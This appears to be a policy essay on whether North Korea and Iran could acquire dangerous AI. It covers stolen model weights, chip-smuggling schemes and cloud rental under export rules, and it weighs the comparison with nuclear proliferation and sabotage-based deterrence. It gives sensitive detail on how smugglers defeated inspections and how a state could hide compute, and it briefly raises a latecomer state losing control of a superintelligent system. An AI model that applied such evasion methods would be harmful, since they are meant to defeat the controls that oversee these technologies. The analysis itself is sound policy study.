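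Suppose a state steals a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two of them. Rounding each weight to half a byte would let the model fit on one, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. A server with eight of the newer H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so one can hold the model at one byte per weight, with a little memory left for the text the model is working on.

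A larger model needs more servers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

| Model | Storage per weight | File size | H100 servers | H200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | Half a byte | 0.5 TB | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion weights | One byte | 1 TB | 2 | 1 |
| 2.8 trillion weights | Half a byte | 1.4 TB | 3 | 2 |
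| 2.8 trillion weights | One byte | 2.8 TB | 5 | 3 |

One or two servers would be enough for a small hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. Staff could have the model read stolen documents, write and test code, or check calculations at any hour. But running 5,000 agents at once would take 100 servers, or 800 chips, if each server could run 50. Getting that many chips past export controls is much harder than hiding one server.

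Even so, running a model costs far less than training it. In 2024 RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 11 trillion words of answers.

### What the weights leave out

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it, chips to run it on and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Using stolen weights therefore takes less expertise than using a crate of centrifuge parts, because the model's abilities are already in the file.

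The file does not teach its owner how to make the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the missing knowledge "algorithmic insights", by which they mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They sort these into three kinds:

- **Training:** how to design a model, choose and clean the data, and keep a long training run on course.
- **Post-training:** how to turn the raw model into one that follows instructions and reasons well.
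- **Deployment:** how to run it cheaply, and how to build the surrounding software that lets an agent use tools.

Some of this is in the weights, but much of it is in code, documents and people's heads. A state that steals only the weights may therefore get worse results than the model's developer does, at least until the state's engineers have built good software around the model. Open models also come without some of this information. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

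Insights are in some ways easier to steal than weights. An important insight can be short enough to explain in a conversation, and people at RAND's workshop worried that staff might reveal one at a party or be overheard on the phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack on insights. Six of these, such as getting secrets out of former employees, were not in their colleagues' study of weights.

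Training secrets are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. China has all three, so these secrets could be worth more to it than any single model. North Korea has very few of the chips or engineers, so it would gain much more from a finished model. It might still steal training secrets to sell or trade, as it has sold and traded missiles.

### How fast a stolen model loses its value

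A stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, while newer models improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods make training compute about three times as effective each year, and that developers also use about five times as much of it. At those rates, frontier models trained a year after the theft would have about 15 times as much effective training compute as the stolen one, although that would not make them 15 times as useful.

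For a thief, the more important comparison is between the stolen model and those anyone can download. If open models stay three to seven months behind, a state that steals a model on the day of its release can use it for that long before something similar is free. An operation of the size RAND describes at level 4 can take a year. By then, an open model might already be better than the one the thieves set out to steal, so they would need lasting access to the company and would have to take whatever model was newest.

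That means theft is not worth the effort for North Korea or Iran at present, unless they steal a model its maker has not released. Theft would become more worthwhile if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. It would also become more worthwhile if AI began to speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger difference in ability.

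## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, but the chips that run them must be manufactured, and very few factories can make the best ones. Governments that want to keep AI from another state therefore concentrate on the chips.

### Who makes the chips and who may buy them

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run advanced AI models. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. The goods needed to build centrifuges come from many more suppliers.

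American export rules also cover foreign products made with American technology, so they apply to chips from Taiwan. They treat the three countries differently:

- **North Korea:** Exporters need a licence for everything under the rules except basic food and medicine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *North Korea export controls*. A UN resolution of December 2017 also bans all countries from selling it machinery and electronics, including computers.
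- **Iran:** The US Treasury runs a comprehensive trade embargo.
- **China:** Exporters need a licence for advanced chips. Whether they can get one depends on the chip and the year.

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In January 2026 it stopped refusing licences for Nvidia's H200 by default and began to judge applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Applicants must list any remote users based in Iran, North Korea and six other places (Federal Register, 2026).

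Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, without saying why. China itself had restricted imports to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### How many chips smugglers take to China

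Almost all the evidence on chip smuggling concerns China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, that smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power, and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time.

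Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year, which gave about 700,000.

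The table shows estimates by year, in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk is a publication about China and technology.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Used the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |

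The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Some of the underlying data is also poor. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and these listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

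The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists catch about a quarter of all smuggling, but its range runs from 10 to 80 percent. If every allegation were true, the total smuggled would be about 375,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80 percent and 3 million at 10 percent.

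Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But countries differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country or territory, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

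### Dummy servers and missing chips

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, Wally Liaw, with diverting Nvidia chips to China inside the company's servers. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* reports that police arrested two of the accused and that the third was a fugitive. The scheme allegedly involved $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 80,000 chips.

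Prosecutors say the servers went first to a company that didn't need so many, and that brokers then sent most of them to China. To fool inspectors, the group allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas. Surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to move labels from real servers to fake ones, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters. More than half a billion dollars' worth of servers reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

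News of other prosecutions does not seem to have deterred the group. Fortune (2026), citing the indictment, reports that in August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a government announcement of arrests for chip smuggling. Liaw replied with a string of sobbing-face emojis and, prosecutors say, continued the scheme.

Other cases are much smaller. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 to a scheme that apparently delivered 1,776 H100-class chips to China. In another case, prosecutors said Janford Realtor, a Florida company that despite its name had never sold any property, had helped to export 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

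The largest alleged diversion after the Supermicro case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips and the Supermicro servers make up almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has settled either case.

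Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about Megaspeed before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told the chairman that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

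Nvidia had strong reasons to play down smuggling, so its admission is good evidence that smuggling happens. But the admission does not help determine whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million.

Inspections can fail even when companies carry them out. Smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before an inspector arrived, according to a press investigation described in Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress.

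### What is known about Iran and North Korea

There is no well-documented public case of data-centre AI chips reaching Iran or North Korea. The public evidence is consistent with anything from zero chips to a few thousand, and the estimates above cover only shipments to China. Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to an illegal export to Iran, but that involved ordinary computer parts.

A North Korean buyer could purchase chips in China that someone else had already smuggled out of American control, without running anything like the Supermicro scheme. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. Only the last stage, moving the chips from China into North Korea, would break the UN ban. One merchant in Shenzhen handled 60 A100s, enough to fill seven servers. North Korea has brought far larger goods across its border with China.

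Small purchases are also the least likely to become public. American prosecutors and journalists look for schemes worth millions or billions of dollars, mainly those involving Chinese companies. If North Korea had bought 100 chips in Shenzhen last year, there would probably be no public record of it. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence against a large North Korean or Iranian cluster, but poor evidence against a few servers.

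### Renting chips abroad

A cloud company owns the chips and customers use them over the internet, so the chips don't have to cross a border. Chinese developers have rented a good deal of computing power this way. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that these developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

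Epoch AI wrote in April that American rules generally allowed such rentals. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has restricted them since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a large amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. Those countries include Iran and North Korea as well as China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

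Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and the threshold is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't stay under the threshold by spreading its chips over several linked sites.

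That threshold is suited to stopping Chinese companies from training large models, but it would miss a North Korean unit that wanted to run a few copies of an existing model. American companies are already barred from serving North Korea and most Iranian customers, so the rule's main effect on these two states may be that data centre operators have to check more carefully who owns their customers.

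In January 2024, Hyuk Kim argued in 38 North that rented cloud computing could undermine sanctions built around physical goods, and urged governments to talk to cloud companies about screening new customers. Data Center Dynamics added that North Korea could rent through shell companies, which it already uses to buy weapons parts, and noted that Kim's analysis did not accuse any provider of dealing with the country. There is still no public proof that North Korea has used cloud services to get around sanctions.

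Renting eight H100 chips would be cheap. In 2025 each typically cost $2 to $3 an hour, so all eight would have cost $140,000 to $210,000 for a full year. Some smaller rental services take cryptocurrency. A hacker could also use a stolen cloud account and pay nothing.

Renting computing power is riskier for a state than owning chips. The provider can cut off a customer without notice, and it keeps records of payments and connections that investigators can demand. But it usually does not see what a customer's programs are doing, so it might notice a false identity before it noticed a hacking operation. A state that wanted to train a model for months would run a much greater risk of losing access partway through.

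### Chips from a patron

Of the two states' patrons, only China makes advanced AI chips in quantity. Huawei's Ascend 910C, released in 2025, performs nearly 0.8 × 10^15 operations a second on paper, about four-fifths of an H100. Around 13,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s, although they would be harder to connect and keep in use. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable. Unless Huawei also sent engineers, a North Korean team would have to use that software without the help Huawei gives its large customers.

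In 2020, American prosecutors charged Huawei with hiding business in Iran and North Korea. The charges concerned telecommunications equipment, and Huawei denied them. No public evidence shows that it has supplied AI chips to either country.

China's shortage of chips makes a large gift less likely. American controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for Chinese factories to produce advanced chips in large numbers, and Chinese developers still prefer Western ones. China also does not obviously want North Korean hackers to become more capable. But the shortage could not prevent a gift of 100 chips, which would cost China almost nothing.

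Russia has less to offer, since it imports most of its own advanced chips. It could pass some on as payment for shells or soldiers, just as it has supplied oil and air-defence equipment.

Either patron could also provide access to computing power without handing over hardware. Many of North Korea's technology workers live in China, where they could use a Chinese data centre. There would be no shipment to North Korea to detect, and if the data centre ran on Huawei chips, no one would need a US licence.

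### What 10,000 chips could do

If North Korea got 10,000 H100s and trained a model on them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. This assumes that each chip achieves 40 percent of its maximum of 10^15 operations a second, because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

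The chips and their cooling would draw about 14 megawatts, only half a percent of North Korea's average electricity output. But the cluster would need a steady supply, and the country has frequent power cuts.

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so the first two figures below are outside estimates. The third is based on the assumption that training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite.

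| Training run | Operations | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4, released March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | 2 months |
| xAI's Grok 4, released July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 4 years |
| A frontier model in December 2026 | About 5 × 10^27 | 40 years |

Doing the last of these in 90 days would take about 1.6 million H100s, which would use more than three-quarters of North Korea's electricity. Newer chips would use a smaller share because they do more work for the same power, but they are harder to get.

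The cost rises just as steeply. One Chinese broker arranged a sale of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost $500 million, a quarter of what North Korean hackers stole in 2025, before laundering fees. The 1.6 million chips would cost $80 billion, more than twice North Korea's national income.

These calculations overstate the difficulty of catching up with older models. If better methods make training compute three times as effective each year, developers could now match Grok 4 with about a fifth of its original compute, which 10,000 H100s could supply in roughly ten months. But North Korea's engineers would have to know those methods, and they would gain little because they can already download a better model. A smuggled cluster of this size would be more useful for running thousands of copies of an open model, or for retraining one to do a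 particular job.

### Chips and centrifuge parts as smuggled goods

| | AI chips | Centrifuge parts |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | About 8 for one copy of a large model; over a million to train a frontier one | Parts for about 1,200 machines to enrich uranium for one bomb a year |
| Replacement | Frequent, because chips fail and become outdated | Frequent with poor machines, but the amount of work per bomb stays the same |
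| Home production | Neither state can make advanced chips | Both states make centrifuges |
| Visibility of the finished site | One server is almost invisible; a large cluster is conspicuous | Low |

The figure of 1,200 centrifuges is based on the performance that North Korea claims for its Yongbyon machines, starting from natural uranium. They could produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb every year for as long as they ran. Uranium enriched in 2010 is still usable now, and the amount needed for a bomb has not increased.

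A smuggled stock of chips shrinks relative to the world's supply even if every chip keeps working. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a smuggled cluster's computing power relative to new sales would fall to 40 percent of its starting level after one year and 16 percent after two. To keep up, the smugglers would have to continue bringing in chips, which would give investigators more chances to catch them. Falling behind matters much less to a state that only wants to run a fixed model to check weapons calculations.

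Breakdowns are a further problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in the hardware, interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Meta had spare parts and could call the manufacturer, but a North Korean operator would need to smuggle in spares and learn to diagnose faults without the manufacturer's help.

The greatest difference between centrifuges and advanced chips is that Iran and North Korea learned to make centrifuges themselves after importing them. From then on, blocking shipments could slow them but not take away their ability to build more. They are very unlikely to learn to make advanced chips soon, since China still struggles to do so after spending enormous sums. Export controls could therefore limit their AI clusters for longer than they limited their enrichment plants.

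Getting chips in would be fairly easy. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 10,000 chips would weigh some 160 tonnes, which eight or ten lorries could carry. Hiding them would be harder than hiding centrifuges. An enrichment hall the size of the one Hecker saw probably uses a few hundred kilowatts at most, whereas these chips would need a 14-megawatt power supply and give off about that much heat. Builders could put the cluster in a tunnel, but they would still have to remove the heat. Satellites could not detect a single server in an office building in Pyongyang, though.

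## Whether the weapons record supports a prediction about AI

North Korea is poor and heavily sanctioned, yet it built hydrogen bombs or something close to them. Many people infer that such a state will get dangerous AI too. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Isolated, ideological states have acquired technology that stronger powers tried to deny them.
2. The routes they used have counterparts in AI.
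3. Those routes would give them a dangerous capability.
4. Denial would work no better against AI than it did against weapons.

The conclusion is that similar regimes will probably get dangerous AI. Each of the four premises could be likely without all four being likely to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 percent. But the conclusion could still be right if a premise were false, because a state might get dangerous AI in a way that has no precedent in the weapons record.

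### How others have used the comparison

The best-known recent comparison is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. The three want governments to track advanced chips much as they do fissile material, and to guard model weights, to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They also expect rival states to threaten sabotage to deter each other from racing to superintelligence.

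Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, notes in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though nearly every other major invention of the 1940s spread around the world. He thinks computing power is the most likely chokepoint for AI, because outsiders can find and watch large clusters of servers. But he warns that the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI breaks down quickly, because inspectors know what a safe civilian reactor looks like, while nobody has agreed which AI work is unsafe.

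AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison for three reasons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold the way they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Third, the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas even a bomb of the oldest design changes how other states treat its owner. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that tens of firms and countries develop AI, and recommends norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to restrict the technology.

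| Who | View of the comparison | Features they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Useful | Governments can track chips; rivals can threaten each other's projects |
| Althaus and co-authors | Useful | Computing power is a key ingredient, like uranium, and fairly easy to monitor |
| Robichaud, in Asterisk | Partly useful | Computing power is a chokepoint; leaders can choose restraint |
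| AI Frontiers | Misleading | AI has many uses, no input to withhold and gradual value |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Mostly misleading | Many firms and countries develop AI |

These writers disagree less than they seem to. Those who favor the comparison are mostly thinking about training the most powerful models, which takes enormous numbers of chips, while the critics are mostly thinking about using ordinary models, which doesn't require as many.

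Writers who favour controls also tend to treat the nuclear record as a success, while it counts as a failure in the four-premise argument. Both descriptions are accurate, because most countries have no nuclear weapons but North Korea, one of the most isolated, does.

### One bomb in five attempts

Isolated states have acquired forbidden technology, but a prediction about AI needs a success rate. North Korea and Iran can't supply one because they are chosen as examples for how far they got, and even so, only North Korea has a bomb. Iraq, Libya and Syria also tried to acquire nuclear technology in secret. Iraq's effort ended after it lost a war, Libya gave its program up in a deal, and an air strike ended Syria's.

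One of the five states built a bomb. Even if the five were a random sample, which they are not, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent. The observed rate also depends on which states are counted. Mao's China and apartheid South Africa were both ideological and fairly isolated when they built their bombs, and including them raises the rate to three in seven.

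The rate also depends on how hard the technology is. All five states had Scud missiles by the end of the 1980s, but only North Korea has flown an ICBM. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that such states will get the easier forms of a technology than that they will get the hardest forms.

Past forecasts overestimated how many states would acquire nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he relied on a secret study that forecast eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had the bomb by then. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built weapons later, but the other four never built any. After India's test the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow, and only three countries have acquired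 the bomb since.

Robichaud thinks the forecasters went wrong by assuming that the main barriers were technical. Most governments that could have built a bomb decided not to. AI forecasters could make the same mistake if they assume that every state that could misuse a model will. There is little doubt that North Korea and Iran are willing to, though, because both already use AI for hacking or surveillance.

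### Files that spread and chips that do not

Most of the routes to weapons have a recognisable counterpart in AI.

| Route to weapons | Counterpart in AI | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of priority | Steady funding for chips and engineers | Close for training a model; running a copied one needs much less |
| Help from other governments | Chips or data-centre access from a patron | Close, though there is no known case |
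| Smugglers and front companies | The same methods, used for chips | Close |
| Foreign experts and repeated failures | Hired engineers and practice | Close for training, loose for running a model |
| Theft by computer | Stolen weights or distillation | Close, but the stolen file is more useful |
| None | Downloading an open-weight model | No match |

AI differs most from the weapons record in two ways, and both make it easier for a weak state to acquire and use. First, anyone can download some AI models, which was never true of a working bomb. Second, a downloaded model is ready to run, whereas engineers still have to build a weapon from a warhead drawing. Libya could not make use of its centrifuge parts, but a government no better organised than Libya's could probably run a downloaded model.

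The need for chips, however, makes AI harder to acquire, because smugglers have to move each chip and can't copy it. AI Frontiers doubts that this matters much, citing large-scale smuggling to China and arguing that Chinese companies could in time match the leading chipmakers. It also argues that people can copy technical knowledge endlessly, whereas nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in only some places.

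North Korea and Iran both have uranium mines, so the bottleneck in their nuclear programs was acquiring the ability to enrich uranium. Neither is likely to make advanced chips soon, so chips may be easier to withhold from them than enriched uranium was, at least until China has a large surplus.

So the comparison of routes works well for a state that wants to run someone else's model, but badly for one that wants to train its own. If anything, it understates how easy it is to run someone else's model.

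### Whether last year's model is still dangerous

A nuclear bomb of 1945 design would still deter an invader, because a single one reaching a city would be a catastrophe, even if the other side had many better bombs. The value of an old AI model is not fixed in this way, and how much its age matters depends on how capable it is.

At level one, where a state uses other people's models, outdated models are hardly a problem because the companies keep replacing them with better ones. However, a company can close the state's account. The harm is real but limited to things like fraud, faster hacking and cheaper surveillance. North Korea and Iran have both already reached this level, so the argument yields no new prediction about it.

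At level two, where a state runs a strong model without its maker's limits, how useful the model remains as it ages depends on whether it is used against opponents who are improving their defences. An old model becomes less useful for attacking a well-defended bank, but not for warhead calculations, which involve no opponent. It also stays mostly useful for domestic surveillance, because the people being watched have few defences and the government controls much of the software they can get.

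Being behind the frontier also matters less for any ability that is dangerous in itself. Suppose a frontier model could guide a small team through making a new biological weapon, and open models could do the same eight months later. A hostile state would then have that ability too, however far the frontier had moved on. The delay would help only if other countries used it to prepare.

AI Frontiers says it is uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people this sort of help. It adds that more physics PhDs also make weapons easier to build, yet nobody regulates physics degrees the way they regulate weapons. But training a physicist takes years, while a state with enough chips could run a thousand copies of a model as soon as it had the model file. The comparison would be reassuring only if models remained much less capable than physicists.

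At level three, where a state trains or improves frontier models itself, the danger could be greatest, but a latecomer might gain the least. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could make the value of AI all-or-nothing by giving its creator a lasting lead. Even the ninth country to build a bomb got a deterrent, but by the time a ninth country built superintelligence, the first might already have an advantage that latecomers couldn't overcome. A latecomer could still do great harm if it lost control of what it had built.

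The premise about danger is already true in a modest sense at level one. At level two it is true for some uses and will become true for more as open models improve. At level three it matters only if a state could reach that level, and neither North Korea nor Iran is close to doing so.

### What fast progress does to denial

North Korea took 27 years to get from its plutonium reactor to its first nuclear test. Another three years would have changed little, because a bomb built in 2009 would deter as well as one built in 2006. In AI, if effective training compute at the frontier keeps growing about 15-fold a year, a state three years behind would face models trained with more than 3,000 times as much effective compute as its own. Denial that only delays a state can therefore be worth far more against AI than it was against weapons, provided that the state's distance from the leader is what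 matters.

The same progress makes any fixed ability cheaper to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If training a certain model takes 10,000 H100 chips today, the number needed to train an equally good one in the same time after *t* months would be:

chips = 10,000 × 2^(−t/8)

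| Years from now | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 156 |
| 6 | 20 |

After about two and a half years, the job would need fewer than roughly 750 H100s, the threshold for the new American rule on remote access. The trend may not continue, and an isolated state would have to learn the better methods, but those methods are hard to keep secret.

A control with a fixed threshold therefore stops restricting access to any given ability within a few years. AI Frontiers argues that export controls only gain time, so governments need to decide how to use it, for example to fix vulnerable software or prepare for biological attacks.

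Efforts to deny states nuclear weapons also had decades to improve, which AI controls may not have. Asterisk describes the early NPT as "more signal than barrier", and governments tightened the system over about thirty years, largely in response to shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Robichaud takes this as a reason not to despair over weak first rules, but it is less reassuring if the dangerous period in AI is much shorter than thirty years.

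The nuclear system also worked largely because most governments did not want a bomb badly enough. A country can give up nuclear weapons with little effect on everyday life, but no government will give up AI, which it wants for its hospitals, factories and armed forces. Norms could still discourage particular uses of AI, or the training of very powerful systems, since few states could train them anyway. But North Korea kept building nuclear weapons while nearly every other country followed the norm against them, so a norm about AI would probably not restrain it either.

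Denial would be much less likely to work if AI could do AI research by itself. *Breakout time* is how long a state needs to go from what an agreement permits to what it forbids, and the 2015 Iran deal was designed to keep it at about a year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if AI could automate AI research, breakout times might be very short even for a state with limited compute. Governments might then have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones. Inspectors can count centrifuges and watch workers remove them, but they would struggle to show that nobody had kept a copy of a deleted system.

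The claim that denial would work no better against AI than it did against weapons is too broad. Denial will probably work worse if a state wants to run a decent model, but it could work considerably better if the state wants to train a frontier model, because the chips it needs are so hard to make and the frontier keeps advancing.

### Threatening to attack data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their deterrence scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a first strike. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the scheme starts from the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination, so no state can let a rival get it first. States would threaten rivals' AI projects with attacks ranging from secretly spoiling a training run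 to physically damaging a data centre.

The scheme has drawn a lot of criticism. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that it works only if governments believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war, and only if the attackers can do enough damage. The paper warns that such threats could escalate to nuclear war, but adds that an unrestrained race would also raise that risk, and does not decide which is worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

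In a RAND assessment of the scheme, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, replies that a bid to dominate other states through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry so hard to knock out that attacking it would achieve little.

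This debate is mainly about the United States and China. At level two, the threat would be close to useless against North Korea or Iran, because nobody can credibly threaten a single server in an unknown office. If either country rented its computing power instead, the target would be a data centre in another country, perhaps China.

A large training cluster would be a better target than a centrifuge hall, because it is easier to find and, for a state that cannot make chips, harder to replace. North Korea's nuclear weapons might protect a cluster, because it could use them to answer an attack. Iran has no such protection, and Israel and the United States have shown in two wars that they are willing to strike it.

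Past strikes on nuclear sites don't clearly show whether an attack makes a state try harder. Iraq worked harder on a bomb after losing its reactor in 1981, but Syria never rebuilt the one it lost in 2007, and Iran seemed in no hurry between its two recent wars. The three governments faced very different circumstances, so these cases are weak evidence either way.

Governments that fear attack may be in less of a rush to build AI than to build nuclear weapons. A finished nuclear weapon protects its owner, which gives such a government a strong incentive to finish quickly. A data centre is as easy to bomb after it is finished as before, so finishing early would not make the state safer unless the models could help it retaliate.

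Fear of attack would more likely push such a state to hide its work. It could split its chips among small sites, rent computing power under false names, or give up on training and rely on copied models. It could also store the weights of any finished model far from the cluster, where they would survive a strike that destroyed the chips. The threat of attack might therefore deter an attempt at level three but encourage forms of level two that are harder to find.

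### Catching up, stealing and future suffering

Althaus and his co-authors offer support for both sides of the argument. They see almost no chance that the most fanatical regimes could close the gap in AI. The leading companies are American, and fanatical regimes tend to do worse science, drive away talented people and have trouble keeping allies. They expect these handicaps to grow over time, so such regimes should do worse the longer very powerful AI takes to arrive.

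The note to that claim gives only one example, the Taliban, who have cut off the internet across large parts of Afghanistan to "prevent immorality". This is weak evidence about North Korea, which trains elite hackers, or Iran, which has thousands of capable engineers. The claim is still right about training frontier models, but the shortage of chips is much better evidence for it.

A regime that can steal technology does not have to catch up in developing it. The same essay says that fanatical governments got advanced weapons partly by stealing from more open societies. It warns that autocracies with strong hackers may be able to steal model weights, and that AI companies are not ready for the most capable attackers. A further note says that model weights are surprisingly compact for something so expensive to train, but still large enough that security measures might work.

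Another note explains why theft could be worse than home development. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists careful enough to build a superintelligence that did what they intended might also be humble enough to give it better values than their own. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a group could steal or adapt the technology without having that humility. The history of weapons supports their reply, since building rockets and bombs did not make the Soviet or North Korean government more open-minded. Copying a finished product takes even less reflection.

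Their greatest worry is about the distant future. Today's fanatical regimes rule a small share of the world's people, which limits the harm they can do. But if civilisation spread through space and its population grew to, say, a million times today's, 1 percent of it would be 10,000 times as many people as are now alive. A regime that ruled only that 1 percent and wanted its enemies to suffer could cause more suffering than there has been in all of history so far.

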